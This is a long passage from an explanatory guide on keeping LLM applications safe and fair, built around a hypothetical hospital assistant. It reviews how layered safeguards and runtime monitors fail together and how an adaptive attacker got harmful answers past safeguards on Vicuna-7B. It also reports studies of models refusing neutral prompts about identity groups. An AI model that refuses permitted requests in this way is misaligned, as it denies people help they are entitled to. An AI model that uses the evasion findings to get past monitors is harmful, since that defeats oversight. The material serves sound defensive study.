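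The hospital would struggle to show by testing that two filters together miss only 0.25% of wrong doses. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need to test them on about 1,200 wrong doses and find that at least one filter caught each dose. The assistant gave a wrong dose in 0.4% of answers, so the pharmacists would have to check about 300,000 answers to find that many. They could write wrong doses themselves, but the filters may catch these more easily than the assistant's own.

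### How often do real safeguards fail together?

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how safe combined safeguards are in AI applications. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a company's live database. Four language models acting as judges and a symbolic guardrail with 174 text patterns each checked every action.

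| Pair of safeguards | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43. To express what a pair is worth, Yang calculates how many independent safeguards of the same average quality would miss as few cases:

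number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

The average here is a geometric mean. For the two judges, ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge adds only about a third of an independent layer. Across all pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. These ranges count a judge as having missed an action if it only referred the action to a person. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, as GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model together were worth about 1.3 layers.

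A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the system. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the share of actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every group of three judges already caught all the additional actions these rules stopped. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions, yet it caught a few that groups of three judges had let through.

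These results favour pairing a language model with ordinary code, but they don't prove that the two fail independently. Few actions got past both, so for some pairs the data are also compatible with a strong association between their failures. Yang also wrote the rule engine, and the test cases come from the same project, which had already used most of them to tune or repair the rules. On the 189 cases kept apart from that process, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. In a test on another team's examples, all the safeguards missed most cases, and the misses of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody in the experiment tried to find an action that would get past both, as a real attacker would.

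The miss rate also depends on whether a referral to a person counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions if its referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. At the hospital, an alert to the duty nurse counts as a catch only if a nurse is there to read it.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly defended model, against an attacker who adapted to each one. The attacker tried to get the model to answer 100 harmful requests and succeeded 74% of the time when there were no safeguards. A classifier trained to recognise harmful content reduced this to 3%, one other safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the classifier, and a different style of attack still succeeded against it 19% of the time.

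For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the classifier, largely the same requests succeeded against both, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model twice, the two sets of successes also had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards therefore came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of the correlation.

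These correlations can't be used directly in the formula for two filters, because the formula requires both filters to receive the same input. Here the attacker wrote new prompts for each safeguard, so the requests were the same but the wording differed. The researchers therefore tested the safeguards together as one system. In every comparison the data allowed, more attacks got through than the separate results predicted. The system also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, since the test sets included harmless prompts chosen because they tend to provoke them. But the gap between the predicted and actual rates shows that safeguards can behave differently in combination, for example because one may change the text that the next one receives.

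The hospital's second dose filter should probably be code that extracts numbers and units and compares them with the leaflet, rather than another language model. The hospital then needs to test both filters on the same answers and count the wrong doses that get past both.

### Promises that depend on conditions

A filter's measured error rate holds only under the conditions of the test. An *assume-guarantee contract* states such conditions explicitly, as assumptions about a component's inputs or surroundings, along with a property the component is guaranteed to have when those assumptions are met. For instance, the dose filter's contract could guarantee that the filter passes an unapproved dose in at most 0.1% of answers, provided that the answer is in English and concerns a medicine with an approved leaflet.

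Another component then has to make sure that the assumption holds, such as code that recognises the medicine and sends all other questions to a pharmacist. If this code wrongly lets through 1% of answers about other medicines, the filter promises nothing for that 1%. The rate of unapproved doses could then be as high as 1.1%:

failure rate ≤ rate at which the assumption fails + failure rate when it holds

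Bensalem and colleagues propose building whole agents from such contracts, in three layers. Each layer's promise provides the assumption the next one needs. In their care-robot example, a caregiver wants the robot to finish all three visits before three o'clock, bring water to anyone who needs it, and disturb nobody's rest.

- The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that forgets the water, enters a room during rest hours or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
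- The *operational layer* checks whether the surroundings lie in the operating domain, and so deals with the closed room and the badly lit corridor.
- The *functional layer* controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass.

Information also flows back. In the third room, somebody has moved the furniture and blocked the place where the robot should put the water. The functional layer reports the obstacle, and the system makes a new plan.

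An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as conditions move away from the assumption. This requires measuring how far apart two situations are. Engineers can measure differences in speed or distance, but nobody has a suitable measure for differences in the meaning of plans written in words.

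### Do the bounds hold?

Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas for the probability that all three layers keep their promises. They illustrate them with reliabilities of *p*<sub>U</sub> = 0.95, *p*<sub>O</sub> = 0.90 and *p*<sub>F</sub> = 0.92 for the user, operational and functional layers. The first formula is the worst case for safeguards that all have to work:

P(safe) ≥ *p*<sub>U</sub> + *p*<sub>O</sub> + *p*<sub>F</sub> − 2 = 0.77

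It is correct and needs only a separate test of each layer. The fourth is also correct, and exact:

P(safe) = *p*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>O|U</sub> × *p*<sub>F|OU</sub>

Here *p*<sub>O|U</sub> is the operational layer's reliability in cases where the user layer worked correctly, and *p*<sub>F|OU</sub> is the functional layer's reliability in cases where both earlier layers did. With illustrative values of 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857. To use this formula, the hospital would need to test each safeguard on the cases that earlier safeguards handled correctly, since these may be easier or harder than average. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a full method for estimating such figures for agents, whose steps depend on one another and whose layers may share a model.

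The second formula, in the May 2026 version of the paper, is wrong. It adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the first bound:

P(safe) ≥ *p*<sub>U</sub> + *p*<sub>O</sub> + *p*<sub>F</sub> − 2 + (sum of the three pairwise joint failure rates)

The idea is reasonable. The first bound subtracts a case twice if two layers fail in it, so the formula adds that case back once. But if all three layers fail in the same case, the formula subtracts the case three times and adds it back three times, as if nothing had gone wrong. Suppose that the layers fail only together, with probability *q*. The true probability of safety is 1 − *q*, but the formula gives

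1 − 3*q* + 3*q* = 1

The second formula therefore gives an upper limit, not the lower one that the paper states. In the paper's own example, with joint failure rates of 2% for each pair of layers and 0.4% for all three, it gives 0.830, but the exact value, from the paper's third formula, is 0.826. Someone who relied on the second formula would think the robot safer than it is, and the error is greatest when one fault disables every layer.

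Adding back only the two largest pairwise rates restores a valid lower bound, because a case in which all three layers fail is then subtracted three times and added back twice. In the example, this bound is 0.81, still better than 0.77.

The third and fourth formulas are both exact, so they should agree, but they give 0.826 and 0.857 because their inputs describe two different robots. If the operational layer fails in 10% of cases and both layers fail together in 2%, then out of every 100 cases, the user layer works in 95 and the operational layer fails in 8 of those. Its reliability when the user layer works is therefore 91.6%, not 94%.

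Bensalem and colleagues also write that strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another, but that isn't true in general. It is true in their example, where the operational layer's reliability drops from 0.90 to 0.75, because perfecting the other two layers would add only 0.13 to the first bound, less than the 0.15 lost. If the operational layer instead drops to 0.88 and the user layer improves to 0.97, the bound remains 0.77. The hospital still needs its separate limits for serious failures, since a total can hide them.

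Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on the same model may all fail at once, and say that assuming independence then makes the result too pessimistic. This is right for their three layers, because all three have to work. It would be dangerous to apply the same rule to two dose filters that back each other up, because assuming independence there could make the system look safer than it is.

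### Are three layers the minimum?

The paper's title claims that an architecture with three layers is "structurally required" for safe agents. The argument depends on when the information for each check becomes available. Someone must check whether the plan is permitted before the robot acts, because physical actions often can't be undone. But nobody can check the state of the corridor until the robot has observed it, or a movement until it has begun. A design with fewer than three separately certified stages must therefore either leave out one of these checks or, according to Bensalem and colleagues, implicitly contain all three stages.

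The last possibility makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because a single component that made all three checks at the right times would count as three hidden layers. If one accepts the three kinds of safety it starts from, the argument shows that a robot needs checks at three different times. It gives less reason to think that three separate components are necessary. Bensalem and colleagues reply that outsiders can't audit a boundary hidden inside a component. This is a good reason to separate the layers, but it is a weaker claim than structural necessity. They report no experiment comparing designs with different numbers of layers.

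The number also depends on the application. The hospital's assistant has no body, so it doesn't need to control forces or avoid collisions. It can read the clock and the patient's record before it makes any plan, and staff can usually reverse a mistaken booking. But a filter can check the assistant's text only after the assistant has produced it. The hospital should make each check when the necessary information is available. For example, the code should check that a slot is free at the moment of booking, since another patient may have taken it while the first was typing.

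### Dividing a risk budget among stages

In some systems with several stages, a given error can occur at only one stage. For instance, the hospital could save money by using a *cascade*, which sends each medication question to a small model first. If the small model's confidence is high, the patient gets its answer. Otherwise the question goes to a larger model, and then perhaps to an even larger one.

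*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a cascade's risk budget among its stages. It defines a stage's contribution as the share of *all* questions to which that stage gives a wrong answer. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. Since at most one stage's answer is accepted for each question, the contributions add up exactly to the cascade's total risk, whether or not the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

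The method works as follows:

1. Choose the confidence thresholds and divide the total budget *α* into a budget *α*ₖ for each stage.
2. Fix these choices, then run the whole cascade on new labelled questions, with a separate set for each stage.
3. Count the wrong answers *m*ₖ that stage *k* gives to its *n*ₖ questions.
4. Approve the stage if (*m*ₖ + 1)/(*n*ₖ + 1) ≤ *α*ₖ.
5. Use the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise switch to a fallback chosen in advance.

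Step 4 uses the test from conformal risk control, which adds one imaginary miss to the count. Like that method, the test guarantees that the limit is met on average, but gives no stated confidence that a particular cascade meets the limit.

Sun and colleagues tried this with three models of 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, with a total budget of 45%. They compared their method with a version that certifies only the cascade as a whole.

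| | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, certified by stage | 16.7% | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| Wrong answers, certified as a whole | 18.0% | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Wrong answers, middle model alone | 15.0% | 13.3% | 30.7% |
| Extra cost of the cascade certified by stage, compared with the middle model alone | 17% | 6% | 4% |

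Certifying each stage separately reduced errors slightly, by four, two and six questions on three tests of only 300 questions each. On HellaSwag, it also cut the cost by 30% compared with certifying the whole cascade. However, the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three tests.

A budget of 45% is also very loose. The smallest model alone gets 25% of the MMLU questions wrong, so the hospital could meet that budget without a cascade or any filter. The method passed at somewhat stricter budgets, down to 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag, but these are still far above the error rates a hospital could accept.

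The clearest benefit of checking each stage is that it shows an engineer which thresholds to tighten. With a budget of 30% on MMLU, for example, the first two stages failed their checks and the third passed easily. The drawback is that a stage can fail even when the total is well under budget. With a budget of 25% on GSM8K, the stages' contributions added up to 18%, but the third stage contributed 3.12%, which exceeded its limit of 3.07%, so the method rejected the whole cascade. A better division of the budget might have avoided this.

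The guarantee also leaves out some errors. If no model is confident enough, the cascade returns the most confident answer anyway, and the method counts this as zero risk even if the answer is wrong. On GSM8K this happened three times, and all three answers were wrong. The method also counts the fallback used when a stage fails its check as zero risk. For the hospital's patients, a wrong dose is just as dangerous when it comes from a fallback, so the fallback would have to be harmless, such as a link to the leaflet.

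Finally, the method counts every wrong multiple-choice answer equally, so it doesn't measure harm. The hospital could replace "wrong" with "contains a dose absent from the leaflet", since the calculation works for any error that a stage either makes or doesn't. But dividing a small error limit between stages requires many more labelled answers. If three stages shared the dose limit of 0.1% equally, each would need at least 2,999 labelled answers with no errors, or about 9,000 in total, while an average guarantee for the whole cascade could need as few as 999.

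## Do fair components make a fair system?

The hospital can add up its safeguards' failure rates to get a worst case for the whole assistant. Fairness is harder to combine, because a justified difference between people in one part of a system can cause an unjustified difference in another. Dwork and Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that a system can be unfair even if each of its classifiers is fair by itself. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances.

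### Two fair selections that are unfair together

In one of their examples, a school's soccer team and orchestra practise at the same time. The soccer tryouts come first, and a student who makes the team can't join the orchestra. Suppose that Ana and Ben are equally good musicians but Ana is much better at soccer.

| | Ana | Ben | Largest fair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of making the soccer team | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
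| Chance of passing the orchestra audition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance of joining the orchestra when soccer comes first | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Ana has a 0.8 chance of making the soccer team, and Ben has a 0.2 chance. This selection is fair by itself if their soccer abilities are at least 0.6 apart, because fairness then allows their chances to differ by 0.6. The orchestra audition is also fair by itself, because they are equally good musicians and each has a 0.5 chance of passing. But each can audition only if the soccer team rejects them, so Ana's chance of joining the orchestra is (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1, and Ben's is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. Their chances differ by 0.3, although fairness allows no difference between equally good musicians.

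Changing the order of priority doesn't solve the problem. If a coin toss decided which activity a student joins after qualifying for both, Ana's chance of joining the orchestra would be 0.3 and Ben's 0.45. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any rule for choosing between tasks when someone qualifies for both, and almost any two tasks, there are classifiers that are fair alone and unfair together. They expect the problem to be common, though the theorem doesn't imply that every combination is unfair. They cite a study of job advertising in which a campaign intended to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers were competing for certain groups' attention.

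Ana's higher chance of joining either activity, 0.9 compared with Ben's 0.6, is a convincing answer to her complaint if she prefers soccer and the school lets her choose. It is less convincing if somebody else chooses, or if one outcome can't make up for the other. For example, a woman who sees an advertisement for kitchenware never learns that it displaced one for a well-paid job. An employer could exploit this displacement by advertising a team-management role so heavily to women that few of them see its technical vacancy.

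### Needing one success, or needing several

Sometimes several decisions produce a single result. To go to college, a student needs to be accepted by at least one, which is an OR combination. Suppose one student has a 0.5 chance at each college and another has a 0.01 chance, and the fairness requirement allows this difference of 0.49. If both apply to two colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the difference grows to 0.73. Dwork and Ilvento show that the combination stays fair if every applicant has at least a 0.5 chance at each college.

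Even then, equally qualified students have unequal chances if they send different numbers of applications. With a 0.5 chance at each college, a student who applies to one has a 0.5 chance of a place, and a student who applies to three has a 0.875 chance. The hospital's patients could face a similar inequality if those who write easily rephrase a blocked message until it passes and those who struggle with the language give up after one attempt.

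In an AND combination, a person needs every decision to be favourable, as when a student needs both admission and enough money to attend. Suppose a university admits ten equally qualified students and then offers each full financial aid with a probability of 0.4. Students whose families can pay will attend anyway, but those who need full aid have only a 0.4 chance of attending. The admissions office and the aid office can both claim to treat the ten students equally, yet attendance depends on wealth. Somebody has to decide which people count as similar for the final result, and here the criterion is probably academic ability. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, had already found that fair stages may not make a fair whole when fairness is measured as equal opportunity between groups. Their example is a company that chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire.

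### When one person's result depends on another's

If places are limited, accepting one person can exclude the next. People with friends at a company often hear about a vacancy first, and the company may fill it before anyone else applies. If the whole list of candidates is available, Dwork and Ilvento propose that the company shuffle it and apply a fair classifier to each candidate in turn until the places are full. If only enough candidates remain to fill the remaining places, the company accepts them all. But if candidates arrive in an order that somebody could manipulate, and nobody knows how many will come, no method is fair. To be sure of filling ten places, the company has to accept the first ten candidates, which leaves the eleventh no chance.

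Quotas can also conflict with individual fairness. Suppose a college has 100 places and must give half of them to a group of 50 applicants. There are 250 other applicants, and each member of the group is matched in ability by five of them. Every member of the group gets a place, but only one in five of the others does. The college may have good reasons for the quota, but it can't meet the quota and also give equally able applicants equal chances.

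*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two fair stages can together produce any amount of unfairness when the second decision depends on who else remains after the first. For example, a company might hire teams fairly and later promote the best performer on each team. An employee who always lands on a team with a stronger performer may never get promoted, while an equally able colleague on a weaker team does.

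The hospital's appointments are also limited. If a false block delays a patient by an hour, somebody else may take the last slot on Friday, so the patient can lose an appointment even if a nurse quickly reverses the block.

### When group measures mislead

Comparing groups is easier than comparing individuals, but it can wrongly suggest unfairness when decisions combine. Dwork and Ilvento imagine two groups, each with an average acceptance chance of 75%. In one group, everyone has a 75% chance. In the other, half the members have a 50% chance and half are certain to be accepted. After two attempts, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second. Yet no two people's chances have moved further apart, and many have moved closer together.

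A group measure can also hide unfairness within a group. Suppose a company wants half of all qualified men and half of all qualified women to see its job advertisement, but a shop outbids it to reach every new mother. If 40 of 100 qualified women are new mothers, the company can still meet its target by showing the advertisement to 50 of the other 60. Qualified men and women see it at equal rates, but no new mother sees it. The company may not notice, because its data are unlikely to include parental status, which may even be illegal to collect.

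### Making the combination fair

The best solution is often to remove the competition between tasks. Dwork and Ilvento describe a school that serves free breakfast at the same time as a class preparing students for a college entrance exam. Hungry students will probably choose breakfast, so the school should pack it for them to take to class. Similarly, the hospital could hold a patient's slot while a nurse reads the blocked message.

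If the tasks have to compete, the school can use *RandomizeThenClassify*. For each student, it draws one activity at random, using the same odds for everyone, and considers the student only for that activity. If both activities are equally likely to be drawn, Ana and Ben each have a 0.25 chance of joining the orchestra, and their chances of making the soccer team are 0.4 and 0.1. The method works because it multiplies every student's chance at a given activity by the same probability, which can only shrink the differences between students. The coach and the conductor don't have to coordinate or change how they judge anyone.

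The drawback is that fewer people get a place. When soccer came first, Ana and Ben could expect 1.5 places between them, but now they can expect only one. Ana may draw the orchestra, fail the audition and never get a soccer tryout. The method is also unsuitable for safety checks, since the hospital can't draw lots to decide whether to look for an emergency in a patient's message.

In another method, the orchestra corrects for the soccer team's effect. Ana reaches the audition with a probability of 0.2 and Ben with a probability of 0.8. Suppose the conductor hears Ana whenever she arrives but hears Ben only a quarter of the time, and accepts half of the players heard. Both then have a 0.1 chance of joining. An auditor who examined only the orchestra would wrongly conclude that the system is very unfair, because the conductor gives Ana a 0.5 chance once she arrives and Ben only 0.125.

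This correction lowers Ben's chance from 0.4 to 0.1 without helping Ana. Even if the conductor accepted everyone he heard, equal chances couldn't exceed 0.2, because Ana rarely arrives. The correction also depends on the soccer team selecting players the same way as before. If the coach started choosing players by lot, the conductor would be treating Ben unfairly.

### What an unequal filter does to bookings

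Suppose a safety filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages from one group of patients and 8% from another. The booking system gives every patient whose message arrives a 50% chance of an appointment. The chances for the whole assistant are then

0.98 × 0.5 = 49% and 0.92 × 0.5 = 46%

This assumes that a block ends the attempt. The booking system treats everyone equally, so testing it alone would reveal no problem.

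The gap may grow if a booking takes several messages. If it takes five, the filter checks each one and the blocks are independent, the chances are about 45% and 33%. If the filter always blocks the same patients, they stay at 49% and 46%. Measuring false blocks per message is therefore not enough, and the hospital also has to count how many patients never finish. (All these rates are illustrative.)

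### How unequal are real filters?

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators on 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English, giving 23,080 more prompts with the same meaning. The table shows results for two open-source filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and for OpenAI's moderation service.

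| Variety of English | Harmless prompts blocked by NSFW-T | Harmless prompts blocked by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same prompts in standard English, but it blocked fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service almost never blocked a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed more harmful ones in most dialects than in standard English. To test whether the filters were just reacting to unusual text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the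 dialect versions did, by one measure of similarity. The errors hardly changed how often NSFW-T blocked harmless prompts, so features of the dialects must have caused most of the increase.

No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, and an image filter's error rates won't carry over to a hospital's filter. But the direction of the error varied with both the filter and the dialect, so the hospital can't predict which patients its own filter will disadvantage without testing it.

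A language model can also refuse some groups more often than others without a separate filter. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests, the user first said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man working in sales. Other requests stated no identity but gave the instruction in standard, African American or Singaporean English. Qwen never refused, but Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white. Using African American English without stating an identity did not have this effect.

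Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 responses as refusals, but only 38 were explicit. The others avoided the task, for instance with a request for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías attribute these replies to a safety mechanism triggered by words about identity, but Gemma may sometimes just have misread an unfinished sentence. In either case, a user who said he was Black had to ask again more often. The hospital should therefore count unhelpful replies as well as explicit refusals.

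Other studies found that particular words or languages can trigger refusals:

- In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused none in either language.
- *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."
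- *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a model refused to produce stereotypes about Mexicans but produced them about the French.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* points out that overall refusal rates can be misleading because some groups appear more often in a test's harmful prompts than in its harmless ones. A model that correctly refused every harmful prompt could then seem biased against those groups.

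### Comparing the remedies

The hospital could give each group its own threshold, set using calibration data from that group. This may be the only way to equalise false blocks without changing the model. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model wrongly flagged more text in African American English than in standard English at every threshold, so no single threshold would have equalised the false flags. But reducing a group's false blocks this way would mean missing more emergencies. The labels may also be biased, and a threshold set with biased labels would preserve the bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people were less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning its author's likely dialect.

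Retraining the filter could reduce both errors, and it doesn't require knowing a patient's group during the conversation. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English, its false-block rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties, with the same total amount of data, eliminated the gap. Even 1% of dialect prompts reduced it to about 0.1 points. But the training and test prompts came from the same machine translations, so the improvement would probably be smaller for real dialect speakers.

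Human review can reverse false blocks, whatever their cause. If a nurse releases nine in ten of the harmless messages that the filter blocks, the first group's chance of an appointment rises from 49% to 49.9%, and the second group's from 46% to 49.6%. But if she releases only half of the second group's messages, perhaps because she doesn't know their language well, that group's chance rises only to 48%. The second group also has to wait for review four times as often. Nor does the nurse see emergencies that the filter missed. *RealGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail that explains its decisions to human reviewers, warns that such explanations may mislead them. A cheaper option is to add a second automatic check where group-related errors are likely. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites one such method, FairToT, which reduced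 disparities in judging toxicity.

A fairness limit on the final outcome covers errors in any component. For example, the hospital could require that the share of patients who get an appointment after asking for one differ by at most 2 points between groups. The assistant in the example would fail, with a gap of 3 points, even though the booking system is fair. However, the hospital could meet this limit without fixing the filter, by giving the second group a 53.3% chance at the booking stage:

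0.92 × 0.533 = 49%

The groups' rates would then match, but the patients whose messages were blocked would still have no appointment, because the compensation would have gone to others in their group.

Outcome gaps are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 49% and 46% at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 4,300 patients per group. It needs only about 200 harmless messages per group to detect the difference between false-block rates of 2% and 8%. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that hospitals and other organisations combine their statistics, because they often hold only small sets of test questions. The hospital should limit the outcome gap and also test each filter separately, because the filter tests need less data and show what to repair.

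### Objections to treating groups differently

Group-specific thresholds raise legal problems. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hospital's message filter isn't an employment test, but the hospital would need legal advice before using a patient's ethnicity to set a threshold. It may not be allowed to collect data on ethnicity at all.

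Using a different threshold for each dialect also raises a moral objection, since two patients with the same score would get different treatment. The objection is strong if a given score means the same risk in both groups. But if the filter overestimates the risk of messages in one dialect, a higher threshold for that dialect corrects the error, and patients with the same real risk get more equal treatment.

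The hospital would have to use software to guess a writer's dialect, and many people mix dialects or languages. A patient put in the wrong group would get the wrong threshold. An attacker could also imitate the dialect with the most lenient threshold. Separate thresholds for English and Spanish are easier to justify, because they don't require the hospital to record anything about a patient's background. For dialects, the hospital would do better to retrain the filter on how its patients write, and to hold patients' appointments while a nurse checks their blocked messages.

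## How are requirements kept once the application is in use?

The hospital can test its assistant on thousands of questions before release, but patients will soon write messages unlike any of them. After release, the hospital relies on monitors, which check the running application against its specifications. A monitor needs a record of what happens, a way to recognise violations, and a way to respond to them.

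At the hospital, the record contains each message, reply and tool call with its time, plus facts from other systems, such as the date of a patient's operation. The monitor cannot detect anything outside the record, such as a patient's phone call to the ward about her leg. Code can check the record for violations of an explicit rule, or a model can estimate how likely a violation is. The hospital decides in advance how to respond to a violation.

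| Response | Example at the hospital | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record that a reply left out the ward's number | Nobody may read the entry in time |
| Warn | Alert the duty nurse | Staff may ignore frequent alerts |
| Block | Withhold a reply that states an unapproved dose | The patient gets no answer |
| Reduce permissions | Let the assistant request appointments but not move them | Staff have to process the requests |
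| Hand over to a person | Let a nurse take over the conversation | Somebody has to be on duty |

### Rules about one action and rules about a sequence

To enforce the rule that the assistant may open only the logged-in patient's record, a monitor needs to look at only one request at a time. The hospital's rule about leg pain is different. If a patient who had surgery in the past six weeks reports new pain or swelling in a leg, the application has to alert a nurse within ten minutes. No single action breaks this rule, because the violation consists of an alert that never comes. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time, the rule is

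G(recent surgery ∧ leg symptom reported → F<sub>≤10 min</sub> nurse alerted)

G means "at every moment", and F<sub>≤10 min</sub> means "at some moment in the next ten minutes".

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) turns rules of this form into countdowns. One of its rules gives a self-driving car ten seconds to move off when the light is green and the way is clear. At the hospital, a report of leg pain would start a ten-minute countdown for that patient. An alert to a nurse would end it, and if the time ran out first, the monitor would record a violation. The hospital would do better to act before then, for instance by paging a second nurse after five minutes.

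The countdown itself is exact, but it never starts if the classifier that reads the messages misses the patient's report.

### Checking a conversation turn by turn

Sometimes a conversation is harmful although each message looks acceptable by itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, check conversations against ten temporal rules, four about a single exchange and six about two consecutive exchanges. An exchange is a user's message and the reply to it. Ordinary code with 58 text-matching rules first turns each exchange into a list of facts, such as "the user states a harmful aim" or "the reply refuses effectively". There are 15 possible facts. One of the temporal rules forbids this pattern:

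F(harmful aim ∧ X(request to continue ∧ substantive help))

F means "at some point" and X means "in the next exchange". "Substantive help" means a reply that has real content, includes at least one kind of usable detail and doesn't refuse.

For this rule, the software first searches for a harmful aim. When it finds one, it checks the next exchange for the second half of the pattern. If that half matches too, it registers a violation. Otherwise, it goes back to searching. Every rule requires evidence from the reply, so a user's message can't trigger an alarm by itself.

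The application holds each reply until the software has checked it. If the reply would complete a forbidden pattern, the application can block it, replace it or send it to a person. Each alarm identifies the rule, the exchanges and the text that matched, so a reviewer can see why the software raised it. Li and colleagues tested the software on three public sets of conversations and compared it with four guard models. The table shows the guard model that detected the most harmful conversations in each set.

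| | SafeDialBench (Chinese) | SafeDialBench (English) | SafeMTData (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,602 | 3,639 | 2,834 |
| Harmful conversations detected by SpecGuard | 98.4% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| SpecGuard's false alarms among the others | 2.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Harmful conversations detected by the best guard model | 62.7% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| That model's false alarms | 3.0% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

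SpecGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it could look across exchanges, while the guard models judged each one separately, but this explains only part of its lead. With its six rules that span two exchanges switched off, SpecGuard still had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.98, while the best guard models had 0.65 to 0.76. With those rules on, it found 381 more harmful conversations in the three sets and raised only 20 more false alarms.

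More than half of the test conversations were harmful, but very few at a hospital would be. Suppose 1 in 1,000 hospital conversations is harmful. At the English SafeDialBench rates, 100,000 conversations would then produce about 97 correct alarms and 10,700 false ones. Patients' ordinary questions would probably trigger fewer false alarms than conversations from a safety test, but the hospital should measure the false alarm rate before it lets the software block replies.

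Li and colleagues prove that the software raises an alarm exactly when the extracted facts match a rule. The proof doesn't cover extracting those facts from text, where a misunderstanding is most likely. Their rules also detect things the assistant did, but the reply about the sore calf was harmful because of what it left out, so the hospital needs the countdown as well.

### Predicting a violation

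Wang and colleagues also try to predict violations. Their software reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then uses recorded runs to estimate how often one situation leads to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability is about 17%. From these probabilities, it calculates the chance that the robot will stay safe from now on. If this chance falls below a threshold, the software either stops the robot or adds a warning to the model's prompt so that the model can change its plan.

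Dantas and colleagues drew on this experiment when they wrote in their survey that runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37% in one study of household agents. The agent ran in simulated homes on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
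| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

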